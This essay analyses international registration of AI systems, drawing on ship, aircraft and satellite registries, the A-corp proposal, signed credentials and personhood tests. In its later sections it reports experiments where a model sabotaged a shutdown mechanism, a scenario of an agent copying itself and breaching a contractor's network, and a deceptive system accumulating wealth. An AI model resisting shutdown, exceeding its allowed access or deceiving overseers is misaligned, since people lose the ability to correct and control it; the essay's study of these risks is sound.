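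American states have competed for company registrations for more than a century, and Delaware has won most of the large companies. Scholars still disagree about whether this has made company law better or worse. Defenders of the competition argue that investors avoid companies registered under bad laws, so a state that wants registrations has to protect investors. This incentive does not protect the Utah dealer, who is not an investor in Calandria and had no say in where it registered. Competition between registers is most likely to go wrong when losses fall on outsiders, as many of those from AI agents would.

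There is less evidence of a race so far than one would expect from this reasoning. Argentina's government moved towards stricter rules in August after objections at home, and The Next Web reports that regulators elsewhere are tightening their rules for autonomous systems. But a single loose register could still cause trouble, because other countries would usually recognise the companies on it.

Differences between countries' laws can also provide useful evidence. Milei expects AI managers to be more cautious than human ones. Nobody knows whether he is right, but a few hundred automated companies might provide some evidence. Alexander and Caviola suggest trying narrow forms of legal status on a small scale. A good trial would limit the number of companies, require them to carry enough insurance to pay their victims, and publish their failures. Opening the register to everyone at once would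 be a poor experiment, especially because foreign customers would be included without their consent.

Countries could get most of the benefit of a common register without adopting one. They could agree to recognise a foreign company run by AI only if it named a person with enough money or insurance to answer for it. Argentina could still register any company it liked, but a company that met only the loosest standards would find it harder to trade abroad. Countries would still need to recognise a company that broke the rule when it was being sued, so that the Utah dealer could bring a claim against it.

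### A worldwide ban as a common rule

Harari has also called at Davos for a worldwide ban on legal personhood for AI. Such a ban would be as uniform as any rules the UN could produce by coordinating registration, and much simpler, because states would need no register of AI persons. If no state could recognise an AI system as a person, no system could be a person in one country and property in another, and none could be a person without a nationality.

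A ban on AI personhood would not replace a product register, because it would not help an official find the owner of a harmful agent. A ban worded like Utah's also might not stop Argentina, whose bill gives personhood to companies. Harari would have to extend the ban to companies run by AI, and define them. A founder could hire a student to approve whatever the agents decided and claim that a human was in charge.

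Alexander replied to Harari in Future of Citizenship's *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*. She agrees that company-style personhood fits AI badly, because it was designed to spread risk across a group of humans. But she says global bans are hard to achieve, and asks what Harari would do instead about systems that increasingly act on their own. She compares these systems to the deodand, an object that medieval law could hold guilty of a death, such as a bale of hay that fell on someone. Modern law holds the owner of the hay responsible, and she doubts that this will work as well for an intelligent bale that can move by itself.

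Her question is fair, but supporters of a ban can answer it for most present systems by making developers and deployers liable and registering the systems as products. This does not work for agents whose owners cannot be found, but personhood would not give those agents an owner either.

The difficulty of agreeing on a ban is also a poor argument for a UN registration process, because many of the same governments would have to agree on something more complicated. If one country refused to join a ban, founders could register their companies there, but other countries could refuse to recognise those companies. They could respond in the same way to a country that ignored common registration rules. Alexander's case for registration over a ban therefore depends on the claim that some future AI systems will deserve recognition. People who reject that claim can get uniform rules on personhood from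 a ban.

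## How ships, aircraft and space objects are assigned to a state

Ships, aircraft and satellites spend much of their time outside the country responsible for them, and treaties determine which country that is. The AI registers now in force have no such rule, but a UN process could adapt one from these treaties. States have assigned ships to flags for centuries, and that system has gone wrong in more ways than the other two. They have kept registers of aircraft since the years after the First World War and of satellites since the 1960s.

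### Ships

Shipowners can largely choose which state registers their ships. Under article 91 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, each country decides which ships it will register, and a ship has the nationality of the country whose flag it may fly. Some countries accept only ships whose owners or crews have ties to them, while others run open registries for foreign-owned ships, according to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. A Greek family with a tanker can register it in Greece, or in Liberia if the taxes there suit them better.

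Article 92 allows a ship only one flag at a time, and the ship may not change flags during a voyage unless it has genuinely been sold or moved to another register. A ship that switches between two flags for convenience can rely on neither, and other countries may treat it as stateless. An American court did this in 1985 to a vessel sailing under a hybrid Colombian and Venezuelan flag (Lapa and Xhelilaj, 2017, *Legal Issues Concerning the UN Convention on the Conditions for Registration*).

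*Flag States* (Barnes, 2015) describes a common exception. A company that leases a ship without a crew and takes full control of it can often register it in a second country for the length of the lease. The first country suspends its flag but may keep the record of who owns the ship and which bank has a mortgage on it. The second country then supervises the ship, while the first continues to protect the owner and the bank.

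Registration gives the flag state duties. Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires it to exercise effective control over its ships, keep a register of them (which may omit small boats), make sure that they are seaworthy and their crews qualified, and investigate serious accidents on the high seas. In return, other countries must normally not interfere with its ships on the high seas. If they think that it is neglecting a ship, they can report this to the flag state, which must investigate. They have much more power when the ship enters one of their ports, where their own inspectors can go aboard.

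There is no world register of ships. The closest equivalent is IMO's numbering scheme, which gives a ship a number that it keeps when its name, owner or flag changes. IMO also runs a database that lists each country's official registry and marks ships whose claimed flag is false.

### The genuine link

Article 91 also requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but does not define one. The phrase comes largely from a dispute over a person's nationality. Friedrich Nottebohm, a German businessman who had lived in Guatemala for more than thirty years, became a citizen of Liechtenstein in October 1939, a few weeks after war broke out in Europe. Guatemala later arrested him as an enemy alien and took his property. Liechtenstein sued on his behalf, but the International Court of Justice held the claim inadmissible by eleven votes to three (ICJ's *Nottebohm Case (Second Phase)*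 (1955)). The court held that other states did not have to recognise a nationality unless it reflected a genuine connection between the person and the country, as Melbourne Law School's *Nottebohm Case (Lichtenstein v. Guatemala)* explains. It did not decide whether his naturalisation was valid in Liechtenstein.

The UN's International Law Commission soon applied the idea to ships. In *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'*, Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025) thinks this was a mistake. Ships are property, and they have a nationality so that some state has to control them on seas that belong to nobody. He notes that the scholar Herman Meyers preferred the word "allocation".

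States never agreed on what the link was. Many wanted the owners, or most of them, to come from the flag state, but national rules varied so much that the commission gave up on a definition. The question reached the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea after Guinea arrested the tanker *Saiga*, which flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Guinea argued that it could ignore the flag because Saint Vincent had no real connection with the ship's owner or operator. The tribunal rejected this argument in 1999, holding that the link is required so that flag states carry out their duties, and that its absence does not let other countries challenge a registration.

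A different ruling would have cast doubt on the registration of most of the world's shipping. Open registries held less than 5 per cent of the fleet in the 1950s and now hold more than 70 per cent, according to TradeWinds. At the start of 2026, owners in Greece, China and Japan had the largest fleets, but the largest registers were Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands (UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026)). These three registers together hold 45.1 per cent of the world's tonnage, according to The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026).

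Open registers, which critics call flags of convenience, can still supervise their ships well. In the industry table described in MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), each of the five largest has at most one weak point out of 19. Shipowners' associations publish the table, and their members like open registers, but it draws on port inspections, which the owners do not control. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho explains that even a country as small as the Marshall Islands can run a good register, which needs a few offices in shipping centres, reputable private firms to inspect the ships, and the power to strike off bad ones.

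He is more worried about states that do not want to control their ships. Gabon let a company in the United Arab Emirates run its registry, which by 2024 was growing faster than any other because it accepted the "shadow fleet", the ageing tankers that carry sanctioned oil. He argues that other countries may refuse to recognise the flag state's exclusive authority over such ships once they have good evidence that it is unwilling to act, though he advises talking to it first. His argument is hard to reconcile with the *Saiga* ruling, but he contends that the tribunal confused the validity of a registration with the duty to respect it. The Cook Islands had little to lose by cooperating, because it expected to earn only about NZ$66,000 a year from its registry, which about 50 ageing tankers in the Russian trade joined in 2024.

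### False flags

Some ships sail under false flags. IMO had identified 587 of them by late November 2026, 11 per cent more than in April (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). They make up about half of one per cent of the world's ships, but many are tankers, which can do a great deal of damage. Of the 529 ships counted in April, 356 had no recognised inspection firm vouching for their condition (Company of Master Mariners of Australia, *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*).

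Fraudsters build convincing websites for registries that do not exist and sell forged certificates through them, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026). Almost 40 countries have reported misuse of their flags. Seventeen ships falsely used the flag of Botswana, which is landlocked and has no ship registry. Malawi, also landlocked, found a fake registry in its name and reported it to Interpol, and the number of ships falsely using its flag fell from 27 to eight in about half a year. Fraud can also affect the international record, because some fraudsters have sent forged papers to IMO to obtain genuine ship numbers.

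A ship with a false flag is stateless. Article 110 lets a warship board a ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it is stateless. On 1 December 2026, an EU naval force used this power in the Arabian Sea to board the tanker *Soufia 1*, whose documents confirmed that it had no nationality.

Boarding seems to have had some effect. The number of falsely flagged ships in Russia's shadow fleet fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026, while European authorities detained more tankers, according to FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026). But a separate worldwide count by the data company Windward found 290 tankers with fraudulent flags at the end of March, about as many as three months earlier (Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*). More of the sanctioned ships have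 also moved to Russia's own register, which gives them a responsible state, but the one with the greatest interest in having their cargo delivered.

### Why the 1986 convention never came into force

The UN has already tried to harmonise registration once, and it failed. Sturmey's *The United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships* recounts how a committee of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, took up the economic effects of the genuine link in 1974. Negotiators finished the convention in 1986. To enter into force, it needed 40 states with a quarter of the world's tonnage between them. UNCTAD lists 15 parties, including Liberia but not Panama, Greece, China or Japan.

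The convention would have required each flag state to have a real tie to its ships, through either their owners or their crews. Lapa and Xhelilaj say that its purpose was to abolish open registries, which gave countries that relied on income from those registries a reason to resist. The negotiators then weakened the text until it no longer threatened open registries. Each flag state would decide what level of national ownership was enough. Its nationals would have to make up a "satisfactory part" of the crew, but the state could consider whether hiring them was affordable. A shipowner with no company in the country could appoint a local representative instead, which would have been easy.

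This compromise is probably why the treaty failed. Joining offered almost nothing to governments that wanted to stop their shipowners from re-registering ships in Liberia, and it only added paperwork for governments with open registries. Another problem was that the rules on leased ships did not settle which country's law would protect a bank's mortgage when a ship was on two registers. Barnes calls the convention a "salutary lesson" in how states resist limits on their sovereignty. A House of Lords committee has since urged Britain to ratify it, but there is no sign that enough other states would follow.

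IMO has had more success by concentrating on what a flag state must do after registering a ship, rather than restricting the choice of flag. Its measures include compulsory ship numbers, audits of governments and support for port inspections. In April 2026, its Legal Committee also approved guidelines on registration itself, according to PortCalls' *IMO Legal Committee approves new ship registration guidelines*. The guidelines are not mandatory, and IMO says no binding international rules govern the registration process.

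Two of the convention's failed provisions would still be useful for AI systems, and neither depends on where the owner comes from. Article 11 required a state to check, before registering a ship, that any earlier registration had been deleted. Article 10 required the local representative to be available for legal proceedings and the state to make sure that those running the ship could pay for damage.

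### Aircraft

The Chicago Convention of 1944 gives an aircraft the nationality of the state that registers it. Under article 18, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in more than one state, though it can move from one register to another. Article 19 leaves the conditions for registration to national law. The Paris Convention of 1919 allowed a state to register only aircraft that belonged wholly to its own nationals. The Chicago Convention has no such rule and does not mention a genuine link between an aircraft and the state that registers it. If an Irish leasing company owns a jet that a Turkish airline flies, the jet may be on the Irish or the Turkish register, depending on the two countries' laws, but not on both.

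The registering state must certify that the aircraft is safe to fly, license its crew and radio, and make sure it obeys the rules of the air wherever it goes. Other states must accept these certificates if the standards behind them meet the international minimum. Article 20 requires an aircraft on international flights to display its nationality and registration marks. There is no full central register, but article 21 obliges each state to tell any other state, or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), who owns a particular aircraft on its register.

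Leasing made this arrangement awkward because inspectors in Dublin cannot easily supervise a jet that spends every night in Istanbul. Article 83 bis, an amendment in force since 1997, lets the registering state transfer some or all of its main safety duties to the state where the airline has its principal place of business. The jet stays on the Irish register, but Turkey becomes responsible for the duties it has accepted. Other countries must respect the transfer once ICAO has published the agreement or either state has told them directly.

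The system broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russian airlines were flying hundreds of jets owned by foreign leasing companies, many of them registered in Bermuda and Ireland. Sanctions required the owners to end the leases. Bermuda suspended the jets' safety certificates because it could no longer be sure they were airworthy. Russia then passed a law that let its airlines register the jets in Russia without waiting for the other countries to remove them from their registers. ICAO condemned the double registration as a breach of the Chicago Convention but could not make Russia reverse it. Article 18's ban on double registration had worked for decades mainly because airlines wanted to fly abroad, where a doubtful registration could ground their jets. That threat mattered less to Russian airlines because sanctions had already shut them out of much of the world.

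### Space objects

A satellite owner has less choice of state than a shipowner, because only a "launching state" may register a space object. The Registration Convention of 1975 defines this as a state that launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If Kenya pays for a launch from India on an Indian rocket, both countries are launching states, and article II of the convention requires them to agree on which of them will register the satellite. Under article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers the satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space.

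Under a separate convention on liability, every launching state can be required to pay for damage a satellite causes, even if another state registered it. The Outer Space Treaty also requires states to authorise and continually supervise what their private companies do in space.

The registering state enters the object in its own register and sends a few details to the UN Secretary-General, who keeps a central register open to everyone. The details include the launching states, the date and place of launch, the basic orbital parameters and the object's general function. States have to send them "as soon as practicable", which sets no fixed deadline, and they often describe military satellites in very vague terms.

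According to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, about 88 per cent of satellites and other spacecraft are on the UN register. This is a good result for a scheme with no inspectors or fines, but a few countries account for most launches, so the figure depends heavily on whether they register what they launch. Some omissions were deliberate. In 1963, when the register was still voluntary, the United States complained that the Soviet Union had left out several failed probes to Venus and Mars.

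Some failures to register came from gaps in the rules. A Dutch company bought two communications satellites, NSS-6 and NSS-7, for delivery in orbit. In 2003 the Netherlands told the UN that it would not register them because it did not regard itself as their launching state. It accepted that it was responsible for supervising them, and later added a separate part to its national register for such satellites. The definition of a launching state works less well when a satellite changes hands after launch, because the new owner's country may have had nothing to do with the launch.

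### The three systems compared

| | Ships | Aircraft | Space objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which state registers | Any state that accepts the ship; the "genuine link" has little force | Any state whose law allows it | A launching state; if there are several, they agree on one |
| Rule against double registration | One flag; a ship that uses two may count as stateless | A second registration is invalid | Joint launching states choose one registering state |
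| Main duties | Effective control, safety, accident inquiries | Airworthiness, crew licences, rules of the air; the operator's state can take these over | Jurisdiction and control; all launching states stay liable |
| International record | Permanent ship numbers and a database of registries and false flags | Ownership details on request | Central UN register, open to all |
| Typical failure | Unwilling flag states and forged registrations | Re-registration in defiance of the rule, as in Russia | Late or missing entries, and satellites sold in orbit |

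### Which rules would work for AI systems

Tern, the stock-ordering agent in the earlier example, is always in some country's territory, so it resembles a ship in port, where the flag state shares authority with the local government. The flag state's exclusive jurisdiction is therefore not a usable model, because no country would accept that only a foreign registering state could give orders about a system on its own territory. A warship's right to board has no equivalent either, because an official who suspects that a server abroad is running an unregistered agent has no right to inspect it.

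Port inspection would transfer to AI much better. A country could check foreign systems before they entered its market and look hardest at those from registers with lax oversight. Shipowners have a reason to choose a respected flag partly because a bad one can mean delays in port. AI developers would have a similar reason to choose a respected register if countries with large markets acted together.

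Copying causes more trouble, because a program can run in many places at once. Each of the world's roughly 112,500 ships is in one place at a time, so if two ships report the same number on the same day, one in the Baltic and one in the Persian Gulf, an inspector knows that something is wrong. A thousand copies of Tern could properly use the same number at once, so a stolen copy would not stand out. Sales create a similar difficulty. A ship's buyer knows that the seller no longer has the ship, but Tern's seller could delete the register entry and keep the program. States could adopt the rule that an old entry must be deleted before a new one is made, but they would need separate evidence of what had happened to the files.

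A rule of one register at a time could still work if it covered only the choice of a lead state. Tern could be on ten countries' product registers, but only one of those countries would have to supervise the developer, answer questions from the others and coordinate a recall. A second state that claimed this role would be in the same position as Russia with the leased jets, and the others could decline to recognise its claim. The other states could also accept the lead state's safety certificates only if its standards met an agreed minimum, as under the Chicago Convention.

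Space law is the best source for a default state, because a launch is a past event whose location nobody can change. A treaty could treat the developer's home state and the state where Tern first ran as its "launching states", and require them to choose one of themselves as the lead state. Their choice would stand even if the developer later moved Tern to servers elsewhere. This would deal with most attempts to escape registration by moving, which a rule based on the servers' current location could not do. The treaty would also need a deadline and a fallback for when the two states fail to agree, both of which the Registration Convention lacks. The developer's state would again be the natural fallback.

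Governments would be unlikely to accept the space rule's liability for AI systems. They agreed to pay for damage caused by private satellites when governments owned nearly all satellites. Few would now promise to compensate everyone harmed by any AI system that a local company had developed, and a treaty requiring this might never enter into force, just as the 1986 convention on ship registration has not.

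Article 83 bis suggests how to divide the remaining duties. If a company in Canada developed a model and a hospital group in Brazil used it to read scans, Canada could remain responsible for checking the model's general safety and security, while Brazil supervised its use on patients. If the two governments published their agreement, everyone else would know which one to ask. This is probably the treaties' most useful rule for AI, because developers and users are so often in different countries. It would work only if both governments had enough expertise and the agreement covered changes to the model, which the developer can make overnight from another country, unlike the replacement of an aircraft's engines.

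Common rules for AI registration should leave out the genuine link as a test of who owns a system. The test did little to keep shipowners from moving to open registries, and an AI company can set up a subsidiary in another country far more easily than it can build a data centre there. The law of the sea assumes that a human captain makes the decisions, but remote servers and navigation programs now make some of them. For ships that depend on such software, Bouyayachen's *Is the Captain a Code?* proposes a better version of the link, which would depend on whether the flag state can supervise and audit the programs, even when the servers are abroad.

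Applied to AI, this would mean that a state could become a lead state only if it could examine the systems it registered. Barnes's account of jurisdiction implies that a flag state cannot send officials into a foreign data centre without that country's consent. But it could make access a condition of registration and remove developers who refused from the register. Small countries could still qualify by hiring expert evaluators, as the Marshall Islands hires private firms to inspect ships, though there are currently far fewer AI evaluators than ship inspectors.

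A central index would be the easiest part to copy for AI. The Secretary-General's register of space objects shows that states will report basic facts about valuable and sometimes secret technology if the form is short. An AI index could list each system's name, developer, lead state and official contact, but states would first have to agree on what one entry should cover. Because ships have sailed under false flags, the index would also need a verified list of real registers. Otherwise a fraudster could set up a website for a fake national AI registry and sell certificates.

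All these rules were made for property, and several would become objectionable if a state recognised an AI system as a person. For example, an owner would be free to choose that person's nationality. Good ship registries also strike off ships that break the rules, and doing the same to a recognised person would take away its legal identity.

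## What technical experts and lawyers would have to settle together

Before anyone could build an international index of AI systems, they would have to decide what each entry refers to. Tern, the agent that orders stock for shops, is a combination of files, running programs, stored records and passwords, and its developer can copy or replace any of these separately. An engineer can find out exactly which parts changed last night, but she cannot say whether the agent that ordered flour in March still exists in June, because the answer depends on why somebody is asking. The flour merchant wants to be paid, a safety inspector wants to find a faulty model, and a court considering an existence certificate would need to know who, if anyone, it was about to recognise.

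### What counts as one AI system

A register entry could refer to any of four things. The model's weights are a file that thousands of businesses may use at once. A running instance is one copy of the model at work and may last only seconds. An agent, in the everyday sense, is a model with its memory of past dealings and its permissions, such as access to a shop's bank account. A legal wrapper is a company or similar body that owns all of these.

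Suppose that in January Tern's developer copies it, including its memory, to serve shops in a second country. In March the developer fine-tunes the model, training it a little further on last year's orders. In June it merges Tern with Plover, the developer's delivery agent, by combining their models and memories. In September it replaces the model with a cheaper one from another company but keeps the memory and permissions. In December it stops the agent and erases the memory, though the original weights remain on a backup disk.

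| Event | Entry for the weights | Entry for the instance | Entry for the agent | Entry for the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Continues, and covers both copies | Continues for the original; the copy needs its own | Splits in two | Continues |
| Fine-tuning | No longer covers Tern; the new weights need an entry | Ends at the restart | Continues | Continues |
| Merging | The combined weights need an entry; the old ones end if nobody uses the old files | Both end and a new one opens | Two entries become one | Continues |
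| Model replacement | Tern moves to the other company's entry | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| Deletion | Continues while a copy of the file exists | Ends | Ends | Continues until someone dissolves the company |

Registering weights would help an inspector who had found a dangerous fault, because every product built on the same model may share it, but one entry could cover thousands of unrelated buyers, so it would not help the flour merchant. Officials would also have to decide how much a model could change before its entry ended. A file can be identified by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, but altering one number among billions produces a completely different hash. A register that relied on hashes alone would end Tern's entry after a change that no shopkeeper could notice. Under a more tolerant rule, engineers would have to measure how much the agent's behaviour had changed,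 and lawyers would have to set the limit.

Registering each running instance of an AI system would be precise, but the entries would be almost useless for obligations that outlast the instance. For example, a merchant who delivered goods on Tuesday could find that the instance that owed payment had stopped running on Monday night.

The agent is closest to what most people have in mind, but copying it makes responsibility unclear. If Tern ordered 400 sacks of flour just before the January copy, two agents now have a record of placing the order, and both have authority to cancel it. A legislature could make the original responsible, or both, and technical facts wouldn't settle the choice. Alexander and colleagues raise the same difficulty about mergers, but leave open whose legal obligations survive when two systems become one. Replacing the model also causes a problem, because the agent's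 entry continues in September even though the part that made its decisions has gone. A safety certificate based on tests of the old model would then be of little use.

The wrapper survives any change to the system inside it, but only because its registry entry doesn't describe that system. That is acceptable for debts but not for a non-fictional person, because an existence certificate has to identify the being itself. Alexander and colleagues note that a birth certificate can still identify an adult because a human body persists and holds together. They know of no clear way to tell whether a model update is more like a person learning something or one individual turning into another.

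If AI systems are registered as products, the best answer is probably to link several entries. Regulators approve a model of car, a number plate identifies each vehicle, and a separate record names its keeper. A recall uses the model approval, while a speeding fine uses the plate and the keeper's record. An AI register could link a model, an agent and a responsible company in the same way, so that each update would change only the entry it affected. This would not work if AI systems were registered as persons, because a court could not divide a right to life among three linked records.

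### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by another team of two lawyers and a philosopher, is the fullest treatment of the problem. It opens with a scenario set in 2030, in which a man asks an AI agent to speed up his home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a rival company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, FBI officers tell the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent named in the logs.

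Legal accountability for what AI systems do requires two kinds of identification. Thin identity connects what an AI system did to a human who may have to answer for it. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable goals, so that the law can penalise an agent directly, for instance by taking its money.

Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is necessary but insufficient. They ask what would happen if a shop worker attacked someone and the law could punish only the employer. An AI system's owner may be abroad, dead or bankrupt, and even a careful owner cannot check every decision, because people use agents to avoid that work. Their argument, like Alexander and Caviola's, requires only that AI systems change their behavior when the consequences of their options change, not that they are conscious. They built a website where readers can watch language models respond to shifting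 legal penalties. The responses are suggestive, but a model that reacts to a penalty described to it might behave differently during a long task in which it was unlikely to be caught.

A story about twins shows why penalties have to take goals into account. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes will not deter Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as either succeeds, one can take the blame while the other carries on. The law should treat the first pair as two agents and the second pair as one.

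Nobody knows which pair the copies of an AI model resemble. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the researchers added that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. But the new wording may also have prompted the models to imitate stories about machines fighting for survival, so this is weak evidence for counting copies as one.

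The boundaries of an AI agent are hard to draw directly, for several reasons. Agents work in swarms, and a swarm may combine models from several companies. An agent's parts can be replaced one at a time until none of the originals is left. Some agents exist for moments and others for years. Copies may share all of an agent's memory or only some of it. Nobody can read an agent's goals from its weights, and two agents that behave alike may have different goals.

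### The A-corp

Arbel and his co-authors propose to avoid the counting problem with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a fictional person that identifiable humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Argentina's automated company is similar, but its founder could be another company, whereas an A-corp's ownership would have to trace back to people.

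Each A-corp would have an identifying number and a secret digital master key. An AI system holding the key could do anything the A-corp was allowed to do, and could issue tokens that gave other systems limited permissions. In the internet story, one copy's token might let it view the network settings but not change them, while another's might let it spend up to $100. Whatever an AI system did with a valid key or token would count as the A-corp's own act, even if a copy had disobeyed instructions, because the law would not recognise any separate person within the A-corp.

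This provides thin identity fairly directly. A victim would find the A-corp and then its owners, who would have the same limited liability as ordinary company owners, subject to the same exceptions for abuse.

The more ambitious argument, for thick identity, starts from the fact that an agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. Whichever system holds the master key therefore has a reason to share control only with systems that would spend the money as it would. For example, one copy of a model might have instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second compare taxi prices but not buy tickets. If it misjudged and shared full control, each might spend the A-corp's money on its own plan until none was left for computing. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to be those whose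 AI systems work toward the same goals. A court could then treat each A-corp as one agent without knowing how many systems it contained.

In terms of the earlier table, the A-corp proposal starts with the wrapper and rests on the prediction that its contents will grow to fit it. This is plausible for agents that manage money over months but less so for a swarm that exists for ten minutes, and nobody has tested it. Badly run human companies can survive for years and do harm before they fail. An A-corp might also pursue a consistent aim dishonestly, although that would put its money at risk.

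Arbel and colleagues say their scheme can govern copies of an AI system whether or not the copies care about one another, provided they are in the same A-corp. But if two copies with the same goal ran separate A-corps, one could run up debts while the other kept the assets. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and the cost of funding each A-corp to discourage this, though Zucca's work on cheap AI entities gives reasons to doubt it. A court could at least look for a common owner. Owners could also weaken the scheme by taking an A-corp's profits and leaving its AI managers with little to lose. Arbel and colleagues admit this, and suggest that a sensible owner might let the systems spend some of the money on their own goals.

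The A-corp proposal would eventually make A-corps compulsory for agents that take significant actions in public, and would require businesses to check an agent's credentials. A voluntary scheme would not help an injured passer-by, which is also Hadfield's objection to private registers. Some agents would lie about their affiliation, criminals on both sides of a deal would prefer secrecy, and honest shops might find it cheaper not to ask. In an ordinary sale, the merchant would see the A-corp's credentials but not necessarily its owner's name, as with a card payment. It is unclear how this fits with the proposal's requirement that changes of ownership go on a public record.

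Two of the objections Arbel and colleagues consider are about power. The first is that a deceptive system might behave well while its A-corp grew rich and then use the money against people. They answer that authorities could seize visible assets, and that lawful wealth would give the system less reason to rebel. That helps only if someone notices in time. The second objection is that A-corps might come to own much of the economy. They reply that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the proceeds. They also accept that agents would operate across borders, and suggest that countries recognise one another's A-corps if these meet minimum standards, much as they could with Argentina's automated companies.

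### What a signed credential can prove

This scheme uses ordinary technology. An agent signs a message with its secret key, and anyone can check the signature against the matching public key. If a register stored the public keys, a merchant's software could confirm an order in a fraction of a second. Web browsers already make billions of similar checks a day when they connect to secure sites, using certificates that lead back to a trusted authority. The register could also publish the limits of each agent's authority. After an accident, investigators could trace the tokens back to the master key and its owner.

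Other designs attach identifiers to smaller units. *IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, which could be a single chat session.

A digital signature proves only that the signer had the key. The signer could be the AI system itself, a thief's program or an employee. Arbel and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a bank would not have to care which AI system it was dealing with. For a register of persons, it would be a serious defect. A border officer can compare a traveller's face with her passport, but an exact copy of an AI system has the same weights and memory as the original and, if somebody copied the key too, the same signature.

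A signature also does not show which model wrote the message. A shop that sees only Tern's orders cannot tell whether the developer has changed the model. Some chips can sign a statement about the software they have loaded, but the shop has to trust the chip's maker and whoever controls the machine. No credential shows that an agent is safe or conscious. An agent without a credential leaves no signature, so the system works only where somebody asks for a signature.

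Security also depends on the authority that vouches for the keys. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company whose certificates browsers trusted, and issued a false certificate for Google's sites, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. If nearly 200 national AI registers accepted one another's signatures automatically, an attacker who broke into the least careful one could forge signatures that all the others would accept.

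Engineers can make signing keys harder to steal, but they cannot decide who should pay when one is stolen. The same technology can support different rules. American law limits a cardholder's loss from a stolen credit card to $50, while the A-corp proposal treats every validly signed act as the company's own, even one signed with a stolen key.

### Which systems could qualify as persons

Deciding what a system is leaves open whether it is a person. Alexander and colleagues take three problems from the philosopher David Gunkel's 2023 book *Person, Thing, Robot*. Determination means choosing the criteria, such as sentience (the capacity to feel), agency or rationality. Definition means saying what those words mean. Detection means finding out whether a particular system meets the criteria. Alexander and colleagues add a fourth, application, which means working out what rights a system that meets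 the criteria would have and making sure governments respect them.

These problems are hard to divide between technical experts and lawyers. Suppose a legislature gave legal identity to machines that can suffer, and the maker of Ada, the care robot, asked whether it qualified. Ada pulls its arm away from a hot stove because a sensor detects damage, and engineers can trace the signal from sensor to motor. Whether this counts as suffering depends on a definition that the legislature probably didn't write. Scientists could not supply one without influencing who gets rights.

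Alexander, Simon and Pinard think there is already enough agreement to make a start. People disagree about whether sentience or moral agency alone is enough for personhood, but they write that there is "near consensus" that a being with both is a person. By moral agency they mean the ability to respond to moral reasons as well as practical ones. They cite no survey, but the claim is plausible, partly because it leaves open whether any machine could have both. Having both cannot be required of everyone, because newborn babies are legally persons but not moral agents.

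Alexander and colleagues argue that the indicators of sentience drawn from rival theories of consciousness are compatible with one another, so a system that satisfied most of them would persuade many experts that it was sentient. They cite a 2023 report in which Patrick Butlin and colleagues listed such indicators, including a shared "workspace" that makes information available to the whole system. Butlin's team found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of that time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one.

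Butlin and colleagues took it as a working assumption that running the right computations is enough for consciousness. Some theories deny this and hold that consciousness depends on living tissue or on the physical structure of the machine. The apparent agreement is mostly among people who already accept the assumption. More testing will not persuade the others, because a program could satisfy every indicator on the list and still lack what they think consciousness requires.

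Alexander and colleagues also suggest that detecting consciousness in an AI system may be easier than checking an asylum seeker's fear of persecution, since people design the system's architecture. But training fills that architecture with billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. A system's statements about itself are also poor evidence, because it learned from the writing of people, who often describe pain and fear. A developer could train a model without such writing, but if that model passed a test for consciousness, the result would be evidence only about that model, not the one on sale.

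Agency is easier to observe, at least in its weaker forms. Arbel and colleagues require only that a system adjust its behaviour to costs and obstacles, and they note that even bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins. That standard may be high enough for fining an A-corp, but it is too low for granting a right to life.

On the PRISM podcast, Alexander discussed the capacity to make and keep commitments as one possible part of a legal test, and called for measurable indicators before any state recognises an AI system. Commitments are attractive because a court could examine a record of kept promises, but they also raise the problem of individuation again. If Ada promises to visit a patient on Friday and its maker retrains it on Thursday, it is unclear whether the robot that arrives is the same one that made the promise.

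Once officials published a test, developers would prepare for it. A company that wanted certificates could train its systems to pass, while one that wanted to keep its systems as property could train them to fail, for instance by teaching them to deny having feelings. People outside the company would therefore have to run the tests and have access to the training records.

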